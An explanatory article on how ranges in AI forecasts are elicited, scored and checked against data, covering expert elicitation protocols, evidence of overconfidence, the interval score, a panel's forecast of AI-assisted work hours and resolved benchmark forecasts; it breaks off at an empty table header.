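# Uncertainty ranges for AI forecasts and how to check them against data

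## What a forecast range says and how it is checked

AI forecasting means estimating how artificial intelligence and its effects will develop. Researchers, forecasting platforms, companies and governments estimate, for example, how much computation companies will use to train AI models, how much electricity data centres will draw, how much revenue AI companies will earn, which laws governments will pass and how worried the public will be. Careful forecasters give a range along with a best estimate, because most of these quantities are so uncertain that a single number would mislead. Published data can later show how good the range was, if the forecaster stated it in a form that can be checked.

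In an invented example, a forecaster's best estimate is that two years from now, people in a country will spend 18% of all working hours on tasks in which an AI tool assists them. From that number alone, nobody can tell whether an outcome of 25% would be a surprise. The forecaster then adds that there is a one-in-four chance of a share below 9% and a one-in-four chance of a share above 28%, so 25% would be unremarkable. A colleague with the same best estimate gives a one-in-four chance of a share below 15% and a one-in-four chance of a share above 20%, so 25% would be well outside the range the colleague expects. A ministry planning training courses would prepare differently for these two forecasts.

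The figures 9 and 28 are quantile forecasts, values that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. That chance is 25% for the 25th percentile, 50% for the median, and 75% for the 75th percentile. A 50% range runs from one forecaster's 25th percentile to their 75th and should contain the outcome half the time. A 90% range runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th and should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the outcome. A forecaster is calibrated if their coverage matches the stated level, and overconfident if their ranges contain too few outcomes. A single miss is not a failure, because even a calibrated forecaster's 50% ranges miss half the time.

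Resolving a forecast means comparing it with an outcome defined by a stated source, date and rule. Useful data usually arrive before the outcome is known, and the forecaster can use them to narrow the range. If a survey taken after one year finds that AI assists 16% of working hours, a final share of 10% becomes hard to believe, and the forecaster might narrow the range from 9–28% to 15–27%. This takes judgement, because the survey measured an earlier date and perhaps a different set of workers. The narrowed range is a new forecast, and the original must still be compared with the final outcome, even if the survey already makes it look poor.

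A statistical confidence interval answers a different question. A statistician computes it from a sample, by a procedure that would cover the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. If 16% of 2,000 randomly chosen working hours involved AI, the 95% interval would be about 14.4–17.6%. It describes the error that comes from sampling, and it is silent on how fast the share will move over the next year. (Much of the psychological literature nonetheless uses "confidence interval" for ranges that people simply judge.)

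The spread of opinion in a group measures disagreement, which is different from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. Experts can also agree and still be very unsure, as when ten of them all answer 18% with a range of 9–28%. If ten experts instead have narrow ranges that don't overlap, each is confident but most of them must be wrong. A pooled distribution, the average of many forecasters' probability distributions, includes both disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty.

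### How experts arrive at a range

Elicitation means turning what experts know into probabilities. People who answer informally tend to stay close to their first guess and defer to senior colleagues, and several protocols are designed to prevent this.

In a Delphi study, a method that researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, each expert answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers then circulate an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers. This repeats until the answers stop changing or the planned number of rounds is complete. Anonymity keeps experts' rank from influencing the answers, but it does not by itself make anyone's range wide enough. Organisers therefore sometimes combine Delphi with a four-step question, which asks for a lowest value, a highest value, a best estimate, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies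 between the lowest and highest. *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* used this combination to estimate, among other things, how many boats reach part of Cape York Peninsula and how many dogs each one carries.

Experts in the four-step format choose their own confidence levels, so analysts have to rescale the ranges to compare them. For example, a range that extends 10 points either side of the best estimate at 60% confidence becomes about 13 points either side at 80%. This assumes that the distance from the best estimate grows in proportion to confidence, but analysts don't ask the experts whether it does. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) point out in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* that rescaling adds noise to already noisy data.

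In the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), a facilitator brings together a small group of experts and gives them a written summary of the evidence. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows the curves side by side, and the experts explain why they differ. The group then agrees on one distribution, which is meant to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion. This gives the group reasons for its distribution, but the result depends on the facilitator's skill in restraining dominant members.

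In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts discuss their estimates but do not have to agree. Hemming describes the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts. Each expert investigates the problem independently and gives a private first estimate. The organisers combine the estimates and show everyone the results, and a facilitator leads a discussion. The experts then estimate again, anonymously, and the organisers combine these second estimates. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, ran the protocol remotely with 76 participants in eight groups, who made estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef.

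Roger Cooke's classical model does without agreement altogether and weights experts by their results in a test. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes the standard form. Alongside the questions of interest, each expert answers "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For every question the expert states the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which cut the number line into four bins. A calibrated expert's outcomes should land in these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst compares those target shares p with the observed shares s over N seed questions:

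T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p), summed over the four bins

A larger T means a worse fit. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions, an expert whose outcomes fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 times into the four bins has a T of 1.5 and a score of 0.68. If the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, six of the ten outcomes lie outside the 90% range, T is 15 and the score is 0.002. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for more concentrated distributions. Experts below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast scores best on the seeds.

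How much performance weights improve on equal weights is debatable. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes equal weights as the most straightforward option, which avoids the uncertainty of assigning weights. Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the two, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises their comparison for using Cooke's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights. In Calleo's simulations, which test the weights on new questions, performance weights without a cut-off reduced the forecast error score to 81% to 87% of the score for equal weights. Weights with an optimised cut-off gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and improved the score little or not at all. The simulated panels deliberately included some badly calibrated experts,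 so the size of the gain in a real panel may differ.

Choosing who should sit on the panel is a further difficulty for AI forecasts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists considered three kinds of panelist. People who know both a risk domain and AI development are scarce. Superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, may match specialists on some tasks, but perhaps not on very technical ones. Language models that play the part of experts are cheap, but using them to estimate the danger from language models is circular.

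### How overconfident experts are

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) analysed 14,800 forecasts by chief financial officers of the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For each forecast, the officers gave an expected return, a low value that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high values form an 80% range, but these ranges contained the actual return 31.5% of the time. The expected and actual returns both averaged about 5.0%. The ranges averaged 14.3 percentage points in width, whereas returns since 1950 imply an 80% range of 40.6 points.

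Hundreds of officers forecast the same number each quarter, so the 14,800 forecasts cover far fewer separate events, and one crash can make every range in a survey miss. In the first quarter of 2008, none of the 280 officers gave a range that contained the outcome. The 31.5% figure is therefore less reliable than one would expect from the sample size. The comparison of widths doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

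Economic forecasters show a similar gap in the American Survey of Professional Forecasters. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968, in which the forecasters were on average 53% confident and right 23% of the time. However, overconfidence depends heavily on how far ahead the forecast looks. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, divides the squared errors in the same survey by the variance the forecasters had stated, which should give a ratio of one if they are calibrated. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was between two and four. A ratio of four means errors were about twice as large as the forecasters had allowed for. In the last few quarters before the outcome, the ratio fell below one, meaning errors were smaller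 than they had allowed for. The estimates are imprecise, and for inflation they never rule out a ratio of one. Many AI forecasts look years ahead, where the evidence of overconfidence is strongest.

Calleo finds that 75.1% of the 453 experts in 45 published studies using Cooke's method, across many fields, had a calibration score below 0.05. A score that low can come from narrow ranges or from estimates that are consistently too high or too low.

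People can give ranges that are too narrow even when they know the limits of their knowledge. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) asked people to estimate the distributions of everyday quantities, such as commuting times among workers in Philadelphia, and compared the answers with real data. The estimated distributions were about as wide as the real ones, but they should have been wider because the participants did not know where the real distributions lay. The participants were aware of this uncertainty but did not know how to include it in their estimates. Someone forecasting AI can make the same mistake by basing a range only on a trend's ordinary year-to-year variation and leaving out the chance of having misread the trend.

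Changing how people are asked for a range reduces overconfidence to some extent. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tried the four-step question in three studies with 21, 24 and 34 epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists. The specialists' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. In the second and third studies, the four-step question did better than a three-point one by 0.61 standard deviations, though the interval around that estimate, 0.04 to 1.18, only just excludes zero. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran divided the full span of possible values into bins and had people give each bin a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. This makes the extremes hard to forget, and it reduced overconfidence, sometimes eliminating it.

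Training and discussion have smaller or less certain effects. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students, who each made 52 forecasts about American football. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to bays in New Zealand, found that experts widened their ranges after a workshop, which is an improvement only if the ranges had been too narrow. Experience alone does little. The financial officers who missed widened their next range from 12.3 percentage points by about 2 points, and by the ninth miss Boutros and colleagues could find no widening. The officers who were worst calibrated at the start learned the least.

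### Scoring a range

*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) defines coverage as the fraction of ranges that contain the outcome, including outcomes equal to either end of the range. Coverage is simple to compute, but it is easy to cheat if it is the only test. A forecaster could get exactly 50% coverage for 50% ranges by answering half the questions with 0–100% and the rest with ranges that are sure to miss.

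The interval score closes that loophole by charging for width. For a central range from l to u at level 1 − α and an outcome x, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it as:

score = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − x) if x is below l, or + (2/α)(x − u) if x is above u

Lower is better. A 50% range has α = 0.5, so each unit of distance outside the range costs four. If AI turns out to assist 25% of working hours, the range 9–28% contains the outcome and scores its width, 19. The range 15–20% has a width of 5 and misses by 5, and scores 5 + 4 × 5 = 25. Other outcomes would have produced other winners:

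| Outcome | Score of 9–28% | Score of 15–20% |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 19 | 5 |
| 22% | 19 | 13 |
| 25% | 19 | 25 |
| 35% | 47 | 65 |

At 22% the narrow range wins although it misses. The break-even point on the upper side is 23.5%.

The factor 2/α ensures that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster raises the lower end of a 50% range by one unit. This reduces the width by one unit but adds four units to the penalty whenever the outcome lies below the range. The two effects balance on average when the chance of such an outcome is one in four, which puts the lower end at the 25th percentile. The same reasoning applies to the upper end. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

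Bracher and colleagues combine a forecaster's median and several ranges into a weighted interval score. With a median m and one 50% range, the score is (0.5 × |x − m| + 0.25 × interval score) / 1.5. For the two forecasters above, both with a median of 18%, an outcome of 25% gives 5.5 for the wide range and 6.5 for the narrow one. The scores remain proper when averaged over many questions, but they are in the units of the variable, so scores in percentage points and scores in dollars should not be averaged together. Long-range forecasts with large errors can also dominate the average, and for quantities that grow tenfold within a few years it makes sense to score the logarithm.

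The main alternative to the weighted interval score is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and requires a full distribution. The two scores can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on 60 hospital beds with a narrower one centred on 80, when the true need is 190. The forecast centred on 60 gets the better logarithmic score because its longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability, but the weighted interval score is better for the forecast centred on 80, which was closer to 190 and would have led to more beds.

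### Why a few outcomes settle little

Ten resolved 50% ranges can easily mislead someone trying to tell a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. A calibrated forecaster has a 17% chance of seeing three or fewer of the ten outcomes fall inside the ranges. An overconfident forecaster whose 50% ranges contain the outcome only 30% of the time still has a 15% chance of getting five or more.

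Dharmarathne and colleagues calculated how many questions are needed to show that an expert is calibrated to within five percentage points. Their test presumes that the expert is not calibrated unless the answers provide enough evidence otherwise. They conclude that it needs at least 50 questions, and more to have a good chance of recognising a calibrated expert. Real exercises usually have between 10 and 30, which can be enough to reveal gross overconfidence but not to show that an expert is well calibrated. In a Japanese study of geological disposal, with 21 experts and 16 questions, the best expert's 90% ranges contained 14 of the 16 answers, and the test still could not certify that expert as calibrated.

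These calculations assume that outcomes are independent. When outcomes share a cause, a single surprise produces many misses. In Calleo's simulations with 100 closely related questions, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below a threshold that only 5% should fall below, because the 100 questions carried the information of about 13 independent ones. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and the oil market, 18 to 21 questions carried the information of 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. If the underlying correlation between any two outcomes is at least 0.25, no number of questions in Cooke's format can carry more information than about 15 independent ones. Correcting for this also makes experts in general look better calibrated. If the seed questions in the 45 published studies carried half the information they seem to,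 the share of experts with scores below 0.05 falls from 75.1% to 52.5%. Sales of AI chips, electricity use and AI revenue all depend on how fast companies spend, so a forecaster who gets all three right may have been right only about that spending.

### What a question has to fix

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. For catastrophes there may be no outcomes to wait for, as Jackson and colleagues note, since preventing them is the purpose of the exercise. For most other quantities, outcomes will come, and the question has to be ready for them. "How much will people use AI at work?" cannot resolve. A version that can must fix five things:

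- The quantity: which workers count, and whether an AI tool assists an hour of work if the worker opened it once.
- The unit: a percentage of all working hours, or of the hours of people who use AI. The two can differ several times over.
- The resolution source, which is the dataset, document or body that decides the outcome, down to the table or survey question if there are several.
- The date, both of the period that the figure describes and of the latest publication that counts. A figure for December may appear the following summer.
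- What happens if the source revises its figure, changes its method or disappears: whether the first published value stands, which source takes over, and when the organisers cancel the question.

Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms cannot resolve a question as broad as when AI will reach human-level general ability, so the platforms substitute concrete criteria, which are usually easier to meet. They think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from expert surveys with wider definitions. A forecaster can therefore be right about the question as written while the development that readers had in mind is still some way off.

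## Work hours assisted by AI: from a panel's answers to a range

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast the development of AI in monthly surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and reports the first three surveys. One question was what share of American work hours would be assisted in 2030 by generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. The median expert answered 18%. The same answers yield three different ranges around that figure, which are easy to confuse.

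### The panel and its weights

The first three surveys drew answers from 339 experts: 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had taken part in the institute's earlier studies. Each survey has five or six questions, which take the median expert 44 minutes and the median superforecaster 90. The institute pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, and members of the public $8 per survey. It also awards prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scores, and for the best written reasons.

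For a quantity such as work hours, panelists see a baseline value and the rules for resolving the question, then give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The Forecasting Research Institute also repeats questions to see how opinions change. It first did so in the eighth survey, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Fewer than one in ten of the experts on the institute's lists took part, and the respondents differed from the invited group as a whole. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. The institute defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Only 8% of respondents worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited.

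The institute corrects for such differences by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It weights respondents so that the panel matches the invited group on one characteristic, adjusts the weights to match on the next, and repeats the cycle until the panel roughly matches on all of them. If ties to effective altruism were the only characteristic, each respondent with such ties would count as half a person (14/28) and everyone else as 1.19 people (86/72). The institute also adjusts for age, experience, gender, continent, education and lab employment, and gives the four professions equal weight. In the first survey, weighting reduced the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and raised the share of lab employees to 16%.

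Weighting didn't change any of the main results much. One likely reason is that the professions made similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Weighting made the lab employees who answered count roughly double, but it adds no information about what those who ignored the invitation think.

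### Three ranges from the same answers

| Range for 2030 | How it is calculated | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 9–28% | The median of the experts' 25th percentiles and the median of their 75th percentiles | The uncertainty of a typical expert |
| 9–30% | The 25th and 75th percentiles of the experts' medians | Disagreement about the best estimate |
| 7.3–34.6% | The 25th and 75th percentiles of the pooled distribution | Both together |

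The range 9–28% describes a typical expert, although perhaps no single expert gave exactly those two numbers. The experts' medians could move much further apart without changing this range, as long as the middle values of the two lists stayed the same. The range 9–30% means that a quarter of the experts had a median of 9% or less and another quarter had one of 30% or more, so it would stay the same if every expert became twice as unsure without changing their median.

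The institute gets the range 7.3–34.6% by fitting a curve to each expert's three percentiles and averaging the curves. At the lower end, the experts' average probability of a lower outcome is 25%. This pooled range is wider than either of the other two, but much narrower than the sum of their widths, because independent sources of spread combine by adding their squares. The widths of 19 and 21 points give √(19² + 21²) ≈ 28 points, close to the pooled range's width of 27.

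The ranges 9–28% and 9–30% are similar because the experts' disagreement happens to be about as large as their own uncertainty. The corresponding ranges differ more on other questions. Members of the public also forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles will provide in 2030. Their median quartiles were 5% and 20%, but their medians were spread over 5–29% and the pooled range was 4–31%. Quoting 5–20% as the public's range would leave out most of the disagreement.

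The pooled range is the one to quote as the panel's 50% range, because readers who can't tell which experts are right have to allow for the experts' disagreement as well as each expert's own uncertainty. The other two ranges are useful for describing a typical expert or the state of the debate, if the writer labels them.

Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that pooling well-calibrated distributions by averaging them produces a miscalibrated one, usually too wide. When the experts' own ranges are too narrow, as is common, the extra width is probably an improvement.

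### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

The institute uses the law of total variance to work out how much each source contributes. Imagine picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from that expert's distribution. The variance of the outcomes is:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one expert's distribution has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 6 points, and another's has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The variances of the two distributions are 36 and 144, which average 90. The means are each 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance of the means is 100. The total variance is 190, and 47% of it comes from the experts' own uncertainty.

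The pooled distribution for work hours in 2030 has a standard deviation of 22 points. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance, and their disagreement about the mean accounts for the other 47%. If the experts agreed on the mean but kept their own uncertainty, the standard deviation would fall only to about 16 points, which limits how much finding out which experts to trust would help.

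Disagreement accounts for more of the variance at longer horizons. For 2025 it made up 35%, and the standard deviation was 5.7 points. Across all questions on which experts gave percentiles, disagreement made up 51% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty 49%.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Variance depends heavily on extreme values, and the experts did not say how far the outcome might rise above their 75th percentiles. The institute's choice of curve determines that, so a different curve would change the split, though it would affect the ends of the pooled 50% range less.

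### A baseline value that doubled

Forecasters saw a baseline of 2% for work hours assisted by AI. The institute had taken that figure from an early version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). Another version put the share at between 1% and 5%, and a later revision gave 1.6–6.6% for November 2024. Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint of that last range, 4.1%, as the baseline in their paper, but the forecasters had already seen the 2% figure.

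The forecast of 18% is nine times the old baseline of 2% but only 4.4 times the new one of 4.1%. Experts who multiplied the old baseline by nine would have answered about 37% had they seen the new one. Those who added 16 points would have answered about 20%, and those who thought directly about working life in 2030 might still have said 18%. The percentiles alone don't show how many experts reasoned in each way, so no simple formula can correct the forecast.

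The mistake is easiest to see in the short-term forecasts. A prediction-market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, reproduces the panel's question and lists the panel's median forecasts as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Forecasters who had seen an estimate of 2% were predicting that the share would double by 2025, but according to the revised estimate, it had already reached 4.1% in November 2024. The trade publication TechInformed reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated the share at 5.2% for January and February 2026.

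### How answers about use become a share of hours

The estimates come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. It has run every quarter since August 2024, with about 5,000 respondents each time. In the notes to their data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming explain how they calculate the percentage of work hours assisted by AI, which respondents don't report themselves. Workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week say whether they used it on one workday, more than one or every workday. They also say how long they actively used it on those days: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. The economists combine these answers with the hours each person worked to get a lower and an upper bound, and publish the midpoint.

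Someone who works five eight-hour days and uses AI for one to four hours a day uses it for 5 to 20 of 40 hours, or 12.5% to 50%. The midpoint is 31%, but if the person uses it for an hour and a half a day, the true share is 19%. Many workers fall into these wide categories. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* reports that nearly a third of those who had used generative AI in the previous month spent an hour or more per workday on it. HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, puts the bounds at 6% and nearly a quarter of work hours for people who had used it in the previous week.

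The bounds for the whole workforce, 1.6% and 6.6%, therefore differ by a factor of about four, nearly as much as the ends of the panel's pooled range for 2030. The midpoint gives a single number for resolving forecasts, but that number would change if the economists altered the time categories or used a different point between the bounds. They already changed the categories once, between August and November 2024, and their series on hours of use starts only after that change.

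The share of workers who "use AI" also depends on the wording of the question. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of workers surveyed in May 2026 said they used generative AI for their job at all. In the same survey and quarter, 39.2% had used it for work in the previous week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. AI assisted 6.3% of work hours and saved 2.2% of them. The panel's 18% is a forecast of the share of work hours, so comparing it with the 45% of workers would wrongly suggest that the forecast had come true years early.

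Even the 45% may be too low, because people report only the AI they notice. Bick and colleagues name ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples in their question, so a worker who accepts an automatic writing suggestion may not think of it as generative AI. The question about "actively using" AI may also miss work done by software agents that run unattended. If an agent spends three hours on a task while the worker who started it attends meetings, the worker may report only the few minutes spent giving instructions.

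### How the forecast compares with growth so far

The share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% in the last quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. It will reach about 13% at the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of points each year, or about 23% if it keeps growing by the same percentage. The panel's median of 18% lies between these two projections, and both projections lie within the pooled range. The same calculations give 8.5% and 9.7% for the end of 2027, so the panel's 8% looks slightly low.

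Most of the growth has come from new users. Bick and colleagues (2026) find that the weekly hours of people who use AI at work have stayed flat since November 2024. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but the increase appears small. Dividing the blog's figures for assisted hours by its share of weekly users gives about 14.5% of each user's hours at the start of the period and 16% at the end, though the two series start a quarter apart.

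If every American worker used AI as much as today's weekly users do, it would assist about 16% of work hours, so new users alone would not be enough to reach the median forecast of 18%. People would also have to use AI for more of their working day, and reaching the pooled 75th percentile of 34.6% would require at least twice as much use per person.

Some evidence suggests that people can come to use AI for more of their work. Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, perhaps because someone who has learned to use it for one purpose can easily try it for another. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI assisted 9.2% of work hours in late 2024 and 15.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Most of that rise came in the last two quarters, after a fall during 2025, so part of it may be noise from a small sample. Even in these occupations, which include some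 of the heaviest users, the share was below what the median expert expects for the whole workforce in 2030.

The data justify raising the lower end of the range modestly. The 2030 figure would be under 7.3% only if the share rose by less than one percentage point in four and a half years, and a one-in-four chance of that now seems too high. A 25th percentile of about 10% would be easier to defend. The upper end should stay roughly where it is until several more surveys show whether hours per user are rising. The panel has done better on this question than in forecasting scores on a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model soon reached the test score that the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030.

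### Questions that the panel settles by vote

The question about work hours resolves with a future edition of the St. Louis Fed study, or with a similar study chosen by experts the institute appoints. Some questions have no such source. One is whether AI progress up to 2030 will be slow, moderate or rapid. The institute described three scenarios and asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. A vote at that time will resolve the question, so the institute can score the forecasts and pay prizes for accuracy. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

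Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not the same as a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 10% to vote for it if it doesn't. The expected vote share is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might also answer 26%, because they expect that share of the panel to mistake it for rapid progress.

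The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. For the first expert, it is 26% if the score is based on squared errors and 10%, the share the expert considers most likely, if it is based on absolute errors. Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey, and at least one respondent later admitted giving a probability instead. The published average therefore probably mixes answers to two questions.

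The institute corrected its paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This fixes the description, but it cannot recover what each respondent meant. Members of the institute have defended the method by arguing that even a forecaster with fixed views can usefully predict what the rest of the panel will say, and that a vote lets the institute reward accuracy. Both are good reasons to keep the vote, but the institute could also ask each panelist directly for the probability of rapid progress. Readers would know what that answer meant, although the institute could not score it.

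The result of a vote also depends on who is still on the panel. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but by only 4% between the second and third. The institute has committed to running the panel until about mid-2028, two and a half years before the vote is due.

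## Test scores and mathematics: forecasts that have come due

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers publish scores with almost every new model, so a benchmark forecast can be checked within a year, while the panel's forecasts for 2030 can't be checked for another four years. Enough benchmark forecasts have now resolved to show whether forecasters guessed too high or too low, and whether their ranges were wide enough.

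### Early contests

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in each of the next three years. They entered full probability distributions, and each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes.

Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH uses problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU uses multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. The other two test computer vision. Something Something v2 uses short videos of people handling objects, and adversarial CIFAR-10 uses small pictures altered to fool the model.

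On both vision benchmarks, the first results missed the forecasters' best estimate but fell within the range they considered plausible. Their forecasts for the language benchmarks were too low. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, but the best model scored 68%, far into the upper tail of their distribution. On MATH, the best score was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to rise to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%.

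Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may be why some forecasters missed on the MMLU question, but it doesn't explain the miss on MATH. One experienced entrant later thought that 50.3% would very probably have exceeded their 95th percentile even without the limit. A separate team that Steinhardt paid, which faced no such limit, had given a score that high only about a one-in-four chance by 2026. The 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022 itself, and a delay of one day would have made the forecast look far better.

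Few teams had tried MATH by 2021. That was a reason to forecast a very wide range, because scores on a new benchmark can jump as soon as people start working on it. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it.

In a larger set of forecasts, on the platform Metaculus, forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved out of 111. Forecasters overestimated computing power and the number of publications, and these errors offset the underestimates on benchmarks, so the forecasts showed no bias when Prieto pooled all the questions. When an outcome fell below the median forecast, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the forecasts had been calibrated,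 it would have been four times as likely to be between the 10th percentile and the median as below the 10th percentile.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI outcomes:

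| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

No single row proves much, and how much all four prove together depends on how closely the outcomes are linked. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. If the Olympiad gold could happen only if the other three did, the chance would be 2.3%. Faster progress in language models than people expected lies behind all four, so the second figure is fairer, but it is still small. On the same assumption, the domain experts' probabilities give 8.6%, which counts against their forecasts, but not decisively.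 These four are not a random sample of the 38 questions, which also covered other indicators of AI progress.

Superforecasters were less accurate than experts on these outcomes, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Forecasters who underestimate progress in AI therefore don't necessarily underestimate progress in technology generally.

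Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The questions favored both rules because many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On MATH, a prediction of no change would have been badly wrong. The result is a good reason to start from the trend, but it does not show that a trend line alone would have predicted the benchmark scores.

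The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on distant risks deserve more trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Of the respondents, 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

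| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
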